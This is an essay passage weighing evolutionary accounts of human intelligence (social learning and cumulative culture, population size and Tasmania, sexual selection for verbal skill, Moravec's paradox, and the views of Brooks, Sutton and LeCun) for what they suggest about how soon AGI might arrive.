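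van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. The animals had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball inside and push the drawer back, which released peanuts. None of them managed this in three months, although about 75 balls lay nearby. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next 39 two-hour sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after seeing at least nine successful attempts. Learning was still far from automatic. A chimpanzee called Renate saw 406 and never solved the box.

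So humans are not the only animals that can learn something they couldn't invent themselves, unless the tested animals would eventually have found the solution. That seems unlikely for the bees, which typically forage for only about eight days. But neither experiment reproduced the accumulation that defines human culture. People invented each skill and trained the first animal, and no later animal developed the skill into something more difficult.

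The bees may not have needed to imitate, either. All five successful learners had followed a bee that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and following it may have carried them through much the same movement. And chimpanzees do not learn every useful skill socially. According to *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary did not learn toolmaking from people.

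In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner says that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species, if it exists at all, but that the puzzle-box results don't rule it out in chimpanzees. The 2024 experiments support her caution and make it more plausible that our ancestors became better at something apes could already do, and that a fairly small improvement allowed knowledge to start accumulating.

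### Population size and the case of Tasmania

Henrich proposed a model in 2004 that shows how a group could gain or lose technology without any change in its members' brains. Everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, which is larger for things that are difficult to make. Learners also vary, by an amount β, so a few surpass the person they copied. If their results follow a particular skewed distribution, called a Gumbel distribution, average skill changes in each generation by

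Δ = −α + β(ln *N* + 0.577)

Skill therefore increases only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For a simple tool, where α is seven times β, the group needs about 620 people. For a harder one, where α is nine times β, it needs about 4,600. A group of 4,000 could keep improving the simple tool but would gradually lose the ability to make the harder one.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had an unusually simple set of tools, and archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made kinds of bone tools that later Tasmanians did not. Henrich argues that this happened because the isolated population was too small to make up for its copying errors.

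Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Henrich also cites Pacific islands, where larger populations had more sophisticated fishing equipment. But *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes Read's objection that some small populations maintain very complex technology.

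The Tasmanian case is doubtful. According to a review of the archaeology summarised in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including clothes and canoes. The same paper describes an experiment with paper planes. Flight distances improved when each participant could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four, perhaps because they couldn't keep several designs in mind. Even the group that improved did no better than people working alone.

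The mathematics also depends on disputed assumptions. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports that Bentley and O'Brien suggested the result may come from the Gumbel distribution and the assumption that people strongly prefer to copy the most skilled. With a normal distribution, the best of 10,000 people is on average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100, so a hundredfold larger population helps much less than it would with a Gumbel distribution. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less under another definition of complexity, and that the available evidence cannot determine which definition is right.

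Population size may matter less than who meets whom. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models separate groups that accumulate different innovations, which migrants combine to create new ones.

If something like Henrich's model is right, AI has an advantage over human culture because developers can copy a trained model exactly, which makes α, the loss in transmission, zero. But identical copies may also have similar ideas, which would reduce β, the variation that improvements come from.

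### Heyes on cognitive gadgets

Henrich regards the human capacity for culture as a specialised product of natural selection. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that much of this capacity is itself cultural. In her view, children learn from the people around them how to imitate, use language and work out what others think and want.

Heyes uses literacy as her model. Adults who can read have a patch of cortex that specialises in written words, although writing is far too recent for natural selection to have produced this specialisation. A specialised mental mechanism can therefore come from teaching and practice. She thinks that genetic evolution contributed less specific changes, such as greater tolerance of others, closer attention to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory.

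Some evidence from deaf people in Nicaragua suggests that mind-reading depends at least partly on language learned from others. When schools first brought deaf children together there in the late 1970s, they began to create a new sign language. Its first users had few signs for thoughts and beliefs, and when tested as adults, they often failed to predict what someone with a false belief would do. Their scores improved after they learned more of these signs from younger people.

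If Heyes is right, the toddlers in the experiment may have learned some of the social skills that Herrmann's team attributed to human evolution from two and a half years of family life. But the Nicaraguan children created a sign language with no established one to copy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply inherit language from their culture. Some experiments also suggest that infants keep track of other people's beliefs before they can talk, though attempts to repeat those results have had mixed success.

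If Heyes is right, developers need a strong general learner and enough of the right experience, but don't have to reproduce an innate language organ or mind-reading module.

### A shorter timeline

Culture supports a short timeline because a single training run on a large share of the written record gives a language model access to much of the knowledge humans have accumulated. Our ancestors had to discover agriculture, algebra and medicine, often more than once, and each child still takes years to learn a small part of what they found. If accumulated knowledge accounts for most of the difference between an ape and an engineer, the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees overstate the work left for AI developers. Developers can start with that knowledge whether language first spread because it carried useful information or because people preferred partners who talked well.

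Even if culture set humans apart, humans had to be able to absorb it. Chimpanzees learn many things by trial and error, but even those that live in close contact with people in sanctuaries pick up very little of what people know. Language models can already absorb most written knowledge. An AGI timeline depends on whether they can also add to culture, as humans do.

### Absorbing culture and adding to it

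In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that current models are the wrong kind of thing to become AGI. They compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information others have gathered. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know without understanding any of it. A language model similarly summarises a huge amount of text and lets people rearrange it, for example by turning a simple argument into ornate prose.

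Culture also needs individuals who observe a changing world, form new theories about it, revise them and set new goals. As Farrell and colleagues put it, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do these things, but they consider existing systems very far from it and don't expect scaling to help. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi repeat the argument and call it a category error to see large models as early versions of self-motivated agents.

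Gopnik had already tested the difference with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in a 2024 paper. They asked participants how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. A ruler is associated with a compass, but a teapot has a round base that can be traced. Children aged three to seven usually chose the useful object, as adults did, while the language models of the time did less well. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

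Human children complicate this argument. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect in an open-ended construction task*, had children build towers one after another and found no cumulative improvement. Yet young children are excellent at absorbing culture, and they grow into adults who can add to it. A learner that mostly imitates at one stage may therefore still innovate later.

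A related argument for a long timeline is that text leaves out the skills that produced it. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and a recipe doesn't convey how the dough should feel. Burke and Wills could see that the Yandruwandha ate nardoo, but they didn't know which steps in preparing it mattered. A model trained on finished work may likewise learn what experts concluded without learning how to reach new conclusions.

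But a learner can sometimes work back from a product to a method. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked people to build baskets that would hold as much rice as possible. Over a chain of builders, the baskets improved as much when people could only examine earlier baskets as when they were taught. The builders already knew a great deal about materials, so the experiment shows only that people with such knowledge can improve a product without watching someone make it. Language models have another way to make up for what their training text omits. Developers reward them for correct answers to difficult problems, so the models can find useful methods by trial and error.

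Open problems in mathematics are a good test, since a correct solution cannot just be copied from an existing one. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The claimed results include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about the geometry of solutions to equations. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

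Anyone can run that check, so no one has to take OpenAI's word for a Lean proof, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The results without a formal proof are less secure. According to The Next Web, OpenAI itself warns that they could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them. Until they have examined them, it would be wrong to count all 722 results as additions to mathematics.

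Even a few correct, original results would refute the claim that a model trained on human text can only rearrange what people already know. They would be weaker evidence against Farrell and his co-authors, who mainly doubt that these models can learn about the world by acting on it. Mathematics suits a machine that learns by trial and error, because it can check a proof quickly and entirely on a computer. A biologist may have to wait months for an experiment, and a politician may never find out whether a policy worked. Models could therefore become major contributors to mathematics well before they can contribute to other fields as people do.

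### Why did culture take off?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, warns against basing a forecast on any account of how human culture began. He was replying to Quintin Pope, who attributes the rapid rise of humans to their new ability to pass on what they learned. Kulveit points out that animals already had ways to do this, such as imitation and changes to their surroundings. The increase in what humans transmit may have resulted from some other change, such as fire, symbolic communication or cooperation between specialists.

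We also can't identify the cause from what is most unusual about people today, because thousands of generations of adapting to life with culture have obscured what came first. Kulveit compares this to trying to explain the origin of chihuahuas from how they differ from wolves. It would be wrong to conclude from chihuahuas' harmlessness that their wild ancestors had an untapped capacity for it.

He also offers a thought experiment in which an ancestor who exactly repeated a certain string of 128 bits gained a 50 percent advantage in survival and reproduction. Our ancestors might have had the ability to remember and pass on such a string for a million years before anyone came across it. Progress would then have been sudden, but for a reason that has little to do with the capacity to learn. If human culture began this way, AI developers cannot tell from its history whether their models still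 lack an equivalent discovery.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, thinks there needs to be an explanation for why humans seem to have become general reasoners and begun accumulating culture at about the same time. He also notes that individual scientists and inventors have made outsized contributions, which is hard to explain if people owe their success only to copying.

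One reply, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that copying and reasoning are the same ability. To copy what someone is doing, rather than just the movements, a learner has to work out what the person is trying to achieve. Another reply is that copying and reasoning made each other more useful, because better reasoners gain more from information that others pass on, and having more information makes reasoning more valuable.

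Orangutans provide some evidence that social learning and individual problem-solving can evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both lived under similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own. This fits the idea that selection for learning from others also improved individual learning, though a comparison of two species cannot establish the cause. If general reasoning did grow out of social learning, models that learn by imitating text might acquire it similarly; otherwise, imitation may not be enough, even with everything people have written to learn from.

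## Did sexual selection for verbal skill produce general intelligence?

Social learning may explain why large brains were useful, but people can do many things, such as algebra, that nobody did while human brains were evolving. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, raised this puzzle in 1869. He argued that people living without writing or formal mathematics had brains only slightly inferior to a philosopher's, although their way of life seemed to require little more than an ape's. Selection favours what is useful at the time, so Wallace could not see how it had produced brains so much better than people needed. He concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

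Few biologists accept that conclusion, and part of the surplus may not exist. Foragers have to track animals, make poisonous plants safe to eat and keep up alliances, which takes far more thought than Wallace assumed. An ability can also have uses that played no part in its evolution, and those uses don't make its origin mysterious. For example, people can play the piano with fingers that evolved for climbing and making tools.

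Darwin proposed in 1871 that sexual selection, which works through success in getting mates, explains many traits that do not help survival. Progovac (2026) writes in *Survival of the wittiest (not friendliest)* that Darwin thought language had evolved gradually in this way. If Darwin was right, some of our intelligence may have evolved because it impressed other people.

### How mate choice exaggerates a trait

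A trait can spread even if it shortens life, because evolutionary success depends on survival multiplied by reproduction. Suppose long-tailed peacocks are 20 percent less likely than other males to reach adulthood, but those that do have 50 percent more offspring. On average, long-tailed males then have 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as many offspring as other males, so long tails spread.

The biologist Ronald Fisher explained how a preference for such a trait can strengthen itself. If some peahens prefer long tails, their chicks tend to inherit genes for long tails from their fathers and genes for the preference from their mothers. When the sons attract more mates, they spread both sets of genes. A peahen who chose a short-tailed male would have sons that few females wanted. Over generations, tails get longer and the preference gets stronger, until the loss in survival cancels the gain in mating.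 This process, called runaway selection, can exaggerate a trait that has no other use.

A preference can also last because the trait reveals something about its owner. If only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a large tail, peahens who prefer large tails get healthier fathers for their chicks. Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that such signals are reliable because they handicap the animals that produce them. Worden (2022), in *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, notes that biologists now doubt whether this is a general principle, and he does not rely on it.

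Worden uses made-up numbers to show how mate choice could enlarge a brain. In his example, survival is highest with a brain of 1.4 kilograms, but the chance of finding a mate keeps rising with brain size. The best compromise is about 2.5 kilograms, where survival is about half its peak. Real human brains are close to the 1.4 kilograms that is best for survival, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that it happened.

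### Miller's theory of courtship

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, applied these ideas to the human mind in *The Mating Mind* (2000). He argued that art, music, humour and conversation evolved largely as courtship displays. *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive* (Driebe, Sidari and colleagues, 2021) summarises his reasoning. About 84 percent of human genes are active in the brain, so a brain that works well is a sign of relatively few harmful mutations. Someone who chose a clever or funny partner would therefore tend to have healthier children.

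Miller gave vocabulary as an example. People know as many as 60,000 words, many with nearly the same meaning, and he suggested that they use this apparently redundant vocabulary to show their intelligence to potential mates. The textbook chapter *Understanding Human Mating Through Language and Culture* reports experiments in which men used more unusual words when they were in a romantic frame of mind. This shows that men use vocabulary in courtship, but not that it evolved for that purpose, since they may also use money or cooking, which did not.

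In a passage Worden quotes, the linguist Ted Briscoe objected that Miller had not ruled out that large vocabularies evolved in some other way, or that they help people communicate. Worden replies that a display of intelligence has to communicate successfully, so the usefulness of a large vocabulary is not evidence against sexual selection. That is reasonable, but it means we cannot tell from the size of our vocabulary whether people acquired it to attract mates or to be understood.

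### Worden's account of language

Worden treats language as the main display of intelligence, while Miller treated it as one of several. Worden thinks natural selection favoured early language because it helped people hunt or make tools. In his account, people then began to prefer intelligent mates, perhaps a million years ago, and language was the fastest way to show intelligence. It was also hard to fake, because a good speaker has to work out what the listener knows and add something the listener can check.

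On this account, the skills of conversation came before words. If one person gets out a saucepan and a companion fetches eggs, the companion has shown that he understood the plan. Words made such exchanges faster and more flexible, and grammar later made them faster still. At each stage, the best communicators gained status and mates.

Worden gives four facts that he thinks natural selection has trouble explaining:

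- The human breeding population stayed near 10,000 for most of the past 2 million years, so language doesn't seem to have helped people survive.
- A large brain needs a great deal of energy.
- Language is much faster and richer than survival requires. Speakers typically take turns within about 200 milliseconds, although foragers could manage with a few hundred words and several minutes.
- No other ape evolved anything like it.

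The population figure is weak evidence. A gene spreads if its carriers do better than their neighbours, whether or not the population grows. If food limits the size of a group and good talkers get more of the food, their descendants can replace everyone else's without the group growing. The argument from speed is better, but fast and precise speech has uses besides courtship, such as coordinating an ambush or winning an argument in front of the group. Runaway selection also explains human uniqueness too easily, because it could have exaggerated almost any other trait instead of intelligence.

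Worden's account includes status gained by impressing anyone, not just potential mates, because high-ranking primates tend to have more offspring. This makes the account more plausible, but harder to distinguish from the view that verbal skill evolved because it helped people win allies.

He also argues that language needed little new brain design. He estimates that evolution added less than one bit of design information to the brain per generation. At 25 years per generation, 2 million years contain 80,000 generations, so evolution added less than 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, in that time. If this estimate is right, language came mostly from enlarging and speeding up existing parts of the brain.

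Worden uses similar reasoning to reject Chomsky's proposal that a single mutation made grammar possible. He estimates a one in a hundred billion chance of 24 useful bits appearing at once in a population of about 8,000. But his formula gives 2^13 × 2^−24, which is about one in 2,000. With a new generation every 25 years or so, those odds would not rule the mutation out.

### Wit and insults

Ljiljana Progovac, a linguist at Wayne State University, thinks sexual selection favoured quick wit in particular. She reconstructs the earliest grammar by removing the layers of a modern sentence until only one verb and one noun are left. Compounds such as "killjoy", "pickpocket" and "turncoat" still have this form, which doesn't show whether the noun performs the action or undergoes it. A tumbleweed is a weed that tumbles, but a tumble-dung is a beetle that tumbles dung.

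Many of these compounds are insults, and medieval speakers coined thousands of them. Progovac suggests that an early human who could invent a funny, damaging nickname would have both lowered a rival's status and impressed potential mates. Words could also replace a physical fight. She cites societies in New Zealand, Ethiopia, Peru and elsewhere in which skilled speakers gain influence.

The compounds show that very simple grammar is enough for a memorable insult. But medieval speakers already had full modern grammar, so their nicknames are only indirect evidence of what people did with the first two-word phrases. Progovac warns against equating wit with intelligence or wisdom. Even if she is right about what mates preferred, we still need to explain how people became good at general reasoning.

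### Do people find verbal skill attractive?

If intelligence evolved through mate choice, people today should probably prefer intelligent or articulate partners. Experiments that change only how someone speaks have mostly found this preference. *Words Won't Fail* (Lange, Zaretsky and colleagues, 2014) had an actor and an actress introduce themselves with the same content at three levels of vocabulary, grammar and fluency. Participants of the opposite sex found the more skilled versions more attractive. *Only Cheap Talk after All?* (2016) used similar recordings and found that verbal skill had moderate to large effects on appeal as a long-term partner, but mostly small effects on appeal for short-term relationships. The preliminary study *Women prefer men who use metaphorical language when paying compliments* found that women preferred metaphorical compliments to literal ones, especially if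 the metaphor was new.

Lange (2014) suggests in *Sounding hot* that women may value verbal skill as a sign of resources, such as income, rather than of good genes. Listeners in the 2016 study did expect the better speakers to earn more. *Sounding hot* compared ratings by 305 fertile and non-fertile women. If verbal skill were a sign of good genes, the fertile women should have been especially attracted to skilled speakers as short-term partners, but the non-fertile women rated the most skilled speakers higher.

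The evidence for Miller's theory is weaker when researchers measure intelligence directly. *Sexual Selection as a Driver of Shared Neural and Reproductive Mechanisms* describes an early study by Prokosch and colleagues in which 204 women watched videos of 15 men and preferred the more intelligent and creative ones. With so few men, a few unusual individuals could have produced the result.

Driebe and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They gave 88 men intelligence tests, then filmed them reading difficult newspaper headlines and trying to make an experimenter laugh within 30 seconds. Different groups of women, 179 in total, rated the men's intelligence, funniness, looks or appeal as partners. In a second study, 763 people took a verbal intelligence test and rated one another after three-minute speed dates.

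In both studies, people could detect intelligence to some extent, but they did not find those who scored higher on intelligence tests more appealing as mates. They found people who seemed intelligent or funny more appealing, but those with higher scores did not seem funnier. PsyPost's *Intelligence and emotional competence appear to have little influence* reports a similar result from speed dates among 87 women and 88 men.

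These results count seriously against Miller, because a preference can only select for intelligence if it favours people who actually have it. But our ancestors usually had more than three minutes to choose a mate, and intelligence may matter more on longer acquaintance. *Married couples’ vocabulary sizes align, hinting at selection based on intelligence cues* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that British spouses have similar vocabularies, even after controlling for length of marriage. That may be because they met through similar schools or jobs, though. Similarity between spouses also does not make vocabularies grow over generations unless people with larger vocabularies have more children.

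### Why are the sexes so similar?

Peacocks have long tails and peahens do not, because peahens do most of the choosing. But men and women have very similar average intelligence, and women do slightly better on some verbal tests. Intelligence therefore probably did not evolve simply because men used it to court women.

Defenders of sexual selection reply that both sexes choose. Human children need years of care, so a man who stays to help raise them also has reason to be selective. The psychologists Steve Stewart-Williams and Andrew Thomas argued in 2013 that mutual mate choice describes humans better than the comparison with peacocks does. Miller adds that people need intelligence to judge it in others, since someone who can't follow a joke can't tell whether it is clever. Men and women also share nearly all their genes, so selection on one sex tends to change the other.

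Studies of preferences partly support this reply. *Words Won't Fail* found no significant difference between the sexes in how much verbal skill added to attractiveness when participants watched videos, but when they heard only the sound, it added more to men's. Discover's *Smart Women are Scary* describes a speed-dating study by economists in which a partner's perceived intelligence mattered more than twice as much to women's choices as to men's. Both sexes may therefore have selected for intelligence, with women somewhat choosier about it.

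But we would also expect natural selection to produce similar intelligence in both sexes, so although mutual mate choice answers the objection, the similarity is not evidence for sexual selection.

### Rivals, partners and food

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed another solution to Wallace's puzzle. He argued that the hardest problems in a primate's life come from other members of its group. Finding fruit doesn't get harder as monkeys get cleverer, but outwitting rivals can, because the rivals can improve just as fast. Such an arms race could raise intelligence well beyond what foraging requires, in both sexes and without any preference for clever mates.

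In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) used a mathematical model to compare this kind of competition with other pressures. Each individual in the model divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. With a larger brain, she can learn and remember more skills, which help her get more energy. The researchers varied how often she faced four kinds of challenge, then looked for the mixture that produced the brain and body size of an adult woman.

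| Challenge | Example | Effect on brain size in the model | Share in the best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | Increases it | 60% |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | Reduces it | 30% |
| Between groups | Two partners competing with two others | Usually reduces it | 10% |
| Between individuals | Outwitting a rival | Can increase or reduce it | About 0% |

The best mixture produced a brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the observed 1.31. Cooperation reduced brain size because partners could rely on each other's skills. Competition between individuals sometimes produced large brains, but it also made energy so hard to get that bodies stayed too small.

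The model is evidence against an arms race between individuals, but it does not test Miller's theory. It includes only females, who reproduce without mates, so there is no mate choice. McElreath (2018) writes in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that the model also leaves out culture, and that some of its predictions are sensitive to details such as how skill leads to reproductive success. The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers could adjust three proportions to fit two measurements. The model gets the timing of childhood and adolescence mostly right, which is a better test, although the researchers also tuned a few other settings to growth data.

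*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used a later version of the model and found that large brains evolved as a by-product of selection on fertility. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that the model keeps survival constant and makes fertility depend only on the number of mature egg follicles. A larger brain therefore could not improve survival directly, and the result follows partly from that assumption. The model's match with fossils is also uneven, since the predicted brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and nearly 1,000 grams before settling near the observed size.

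Comparisons between living primates also favour ecology, but less decisively. Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet was consistently associated with brain size, and found some evidence for social life as well. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found that the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicted whole-brain size well. Population density, a rough measure of social demands, predicted the size of the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, about as well as distance did, but was a much weaker predictor for the brain as a whole. Practical problems may have driven much of the growth in brain size, while social life may have shaped particular regions.

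### Does learning to talk produce thought?

If competition over conversation produced general intelligence, that would be a reason to expect AGI soon. To impress people on any subject, a speaker needed to know about animals, tools, plans and other people. Similarly, a language model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict what a well-informed person will write next. Developers already have an enormous record of human talk to train models on, so they may not need to train general thought separately.

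This inference has a serious gap even if Worden's history is right. Sexual selection acted on apes that could already see, plan and deal with one another, while a language model starts with random parameters and must learn from text what our ancestors could do before they spoke. Pretraining also rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text would impress anyone. Later training on people's ratings of the model's answers is more like mate choice, but it may teach the model to sound intelligent more than to reason well. Worden himself argues in *The Evolution of Language and Human Rationality* (2024) that people think partly by rehearsing conversations for an imagined audience, and less rationally than they like to think.

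The opposite inference supports a long timeline. If language came late to a mind that was already capable, a model trained on language may have acquired language without the much older abilities that support it. Developers might then have to build those abilities, including perception and movement, before they reach AGI. In 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues made the related argument that language models had largely mastered the patterns of language but were much less reliable at using language to reason and understand the world.

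Neuroscience provides a partial test of both inferences. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed evidence that language and reasoning are separable in the brain. A network of areas, usually on the left side, responds strongly when people understand or produce sentences, but responds little when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what someone else is thinking. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about causes. Other people speak fluently but have severe difficulty reasoning.

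So thought is not just silent speech, and a brain that can produce good sentences does not necessarily reason well. This is evidence against the simplest argument for a short timeline, that language ability and general intelligence are the same thing. But Worden's theory could be true even if they are different. People who reasoned better would have had more interesting things to say, so selection for conversation could have improved a separate reasoning system. Most people with aphasia had decades of language before their injury, so their abilities show only that an adult can reason without it. A child may still need language to develop some kinds of reasoning, as the early Nicaraguan signers' difficulty understanding false beliefs suggests.

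The findings fit the argument for a long timeline better, but they describe how the brain divides its functions, not what a neural network can learn from text. Much text records reasoning. Following the argument of an unfamiliar proof helps a network predict the next line, and the network may learn to do this in ways that are separate from its knowledge of grammar. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, especially at mathematics and programming, partly because developers trained them with rewards for correct answers. Fluency alone did not guarantee good reasoning, but developers have improved reasoning without first reproducing the evolution of apes.

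### Judging machines by their speech

People who evolved to judge minds by their speech may overrate the intelligence of machines that speak well. This doesn't depend on sexual selection, because anyone choosing an ally or a teacher would also benefit from judging intelligence through conversation. Mahowald, Ivanova and their co-authors describe the mistake as assuming that anything good at language must be good at thinking. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their statements into questions.

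Speech can mislead us about people as well. In *Men Who Compliment a Woman's Appearance Using Metaphorical Language*, women rated men's intelligence from compliments the men had written. When the compliments were for a date, the ratings correlated with the men's vocabulary scores (0.41) but not significantly with their scores on a non-verbal reasoning test. People with larger vocabularies usually reason better too, so judging someone's reasoning by their vocabulary often leads to only a small mistake. A language model learns from far more text than any person can read, so we can infer much less about its reasoning from its vocabulary.

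This bias is a reason to give less weight to impressive conversations when estimating when AGI will arrive, though it doesn't suggest that AGI is far away. A computer-checked proof or a program that passes tests its author never saw is better evidence. Such evidence also helps correct the opposite mistake, since people may underrate systems that think well but communicate badly.

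## Does the long evolution of perception and movement mean that the hard part remains?

People who expect AGI to take a long time often argue that machines have so far learned only the skills that evolved last. Animals had been finding food, avoiding predators and moving through cluttered places for hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke or did arithmetic. If the time a skill took to evolve reflects its difficulty, a machine that writes well and proves theorems may have learned only the easier skills.

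### Moravec's paradox

The argument grew out of disappointment with early robots. By 1965, as Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* (1991), computers could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The pure reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a machine for moving ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

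Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. In a passage from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which AI as Normal Technology quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and thought it worked only because it rested on much older knowledge of how to sense and move. He argued that evolution has had so long to improve seeing and moving that everyone is an expert at them, so nobody notices how difficult they are. In his view, abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard because we are still bad at it.

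Moravec treated the evolutionary gap as a gap in computing power, which he expected to close within decades. He estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second, based on the circuits in the retina that detect edges and motion. He thought that the average computer of 1991 was a million times less capable than a person at perception and movement. Computers had been getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, and at that rate a millionfold gap would close in forty years, around 2031. So he expected robots with the competence of reptiles in 2000–2010, ones that learn like small mammals in 2010–2020, ones as smart as monkeys in 2020–2030 and ones with most human abilities in 2030–2040.

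In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. Hardware has reached his estimate of ten trillion operations per second roughly on time, and a graphics card for video games now exceeds it. But no robot has the general competence of a monkey. Either Moravec greatly underestimated the computation a brain performs or, more probably, robots also lacked something other than speed.

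### Brooks's chronology

Brooks used the evolutionary record to decide what AI researchers should build first. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, he dates single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates to 550 million, mammals to 250 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. By these dates, 84 percent of the history of life had passed before vertebrates appeared, and 99.9 percent before humans did. He inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are fairly simple for a creature that can already move around and react to a changing world.

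He advised building complete but simple creatures, then improving them. He gave one of his robots a layer of control that avoided obstacles, then a second that made it wander and a third that sent it towards distant places. Each layer had to work in the real world before he added another, much as evolution could only modify animals that already functioned. On this view, AI has to match an insect before it can match a person.

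The chronology exaggerates the case, because engineers can skip the roughly 3 billion years before the first nervous systems. If we count from the first nervous systems, perception and movement are still about 110,000 times as old as writing, down from 700,000 times.

Language models are a bigger problem for Brooks, because they write fluently and do a good deal of reasoning without the older skills of perception and movement. He can reply that they imitate creatures that have those skills, and that they will fail where imitation is not enough. Today's defenders of the argument believe something similar.

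### Squirrels and cats

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. He said in Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He called language a small veneer on the surface, almost the same phrase Moravec used for reasoning.

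Sutton bases his argument on how animals learn. A squirrel predicts what will happen, tries things and adjusts when the result surprises it, without anyone showing it the right answers. A language model learns from text what a person would say next, which in Sutton's view is different from learning what will happen in the world. Unexpected events do not change the model once it is in use. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem often abandons a failing approach and starts again. He also cited Henrich's work on culture, arguing that people have to learn from others how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic because nobody can work it out alone. Sutton agreed about seals but considered learning from others a small addition to prediction and trial and error.

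It is hard to say how small. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has also put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is much more than a veneer. He has not measured either, and even if the quarter were exact, a forecaster would still need to know how long the rest will take.

According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in July 2026 that there were no domestic robots and that no machine could do what a house cat can. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world. He thinks they lack a world model, which predicts what will happen next from the current state of the world and a possible action. An animal with such a model can plan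 by comparing the likely results of different actions.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun also explains why text was easier. A program can give a probability to every word that might come next, he says, because the number of words is limited. It cannot do the same for every possible next frame of a video, most of whose details are unpredictable, so his own systems try to predict only an abstract summary of the scene. If he is right, machines learned language first because it comes in discrete symbols, and how recently it evolved mattered little.

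To support this, he calculates that all the text on the internet amounts to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes over around 16,000 waking hours, or nearly 2 megabytes per second. But a byte of video usually contains much less new information than a byte of text. Children born blind miss nearly all of this visual data and still grow up with normal intelligence, so its quantity cannot be what makes a child intelligent.

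The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals don't learn most of what they do, because their genomes specify much of their brains' wiring. If he is right, robots lack that inherited wiring as well as experience.

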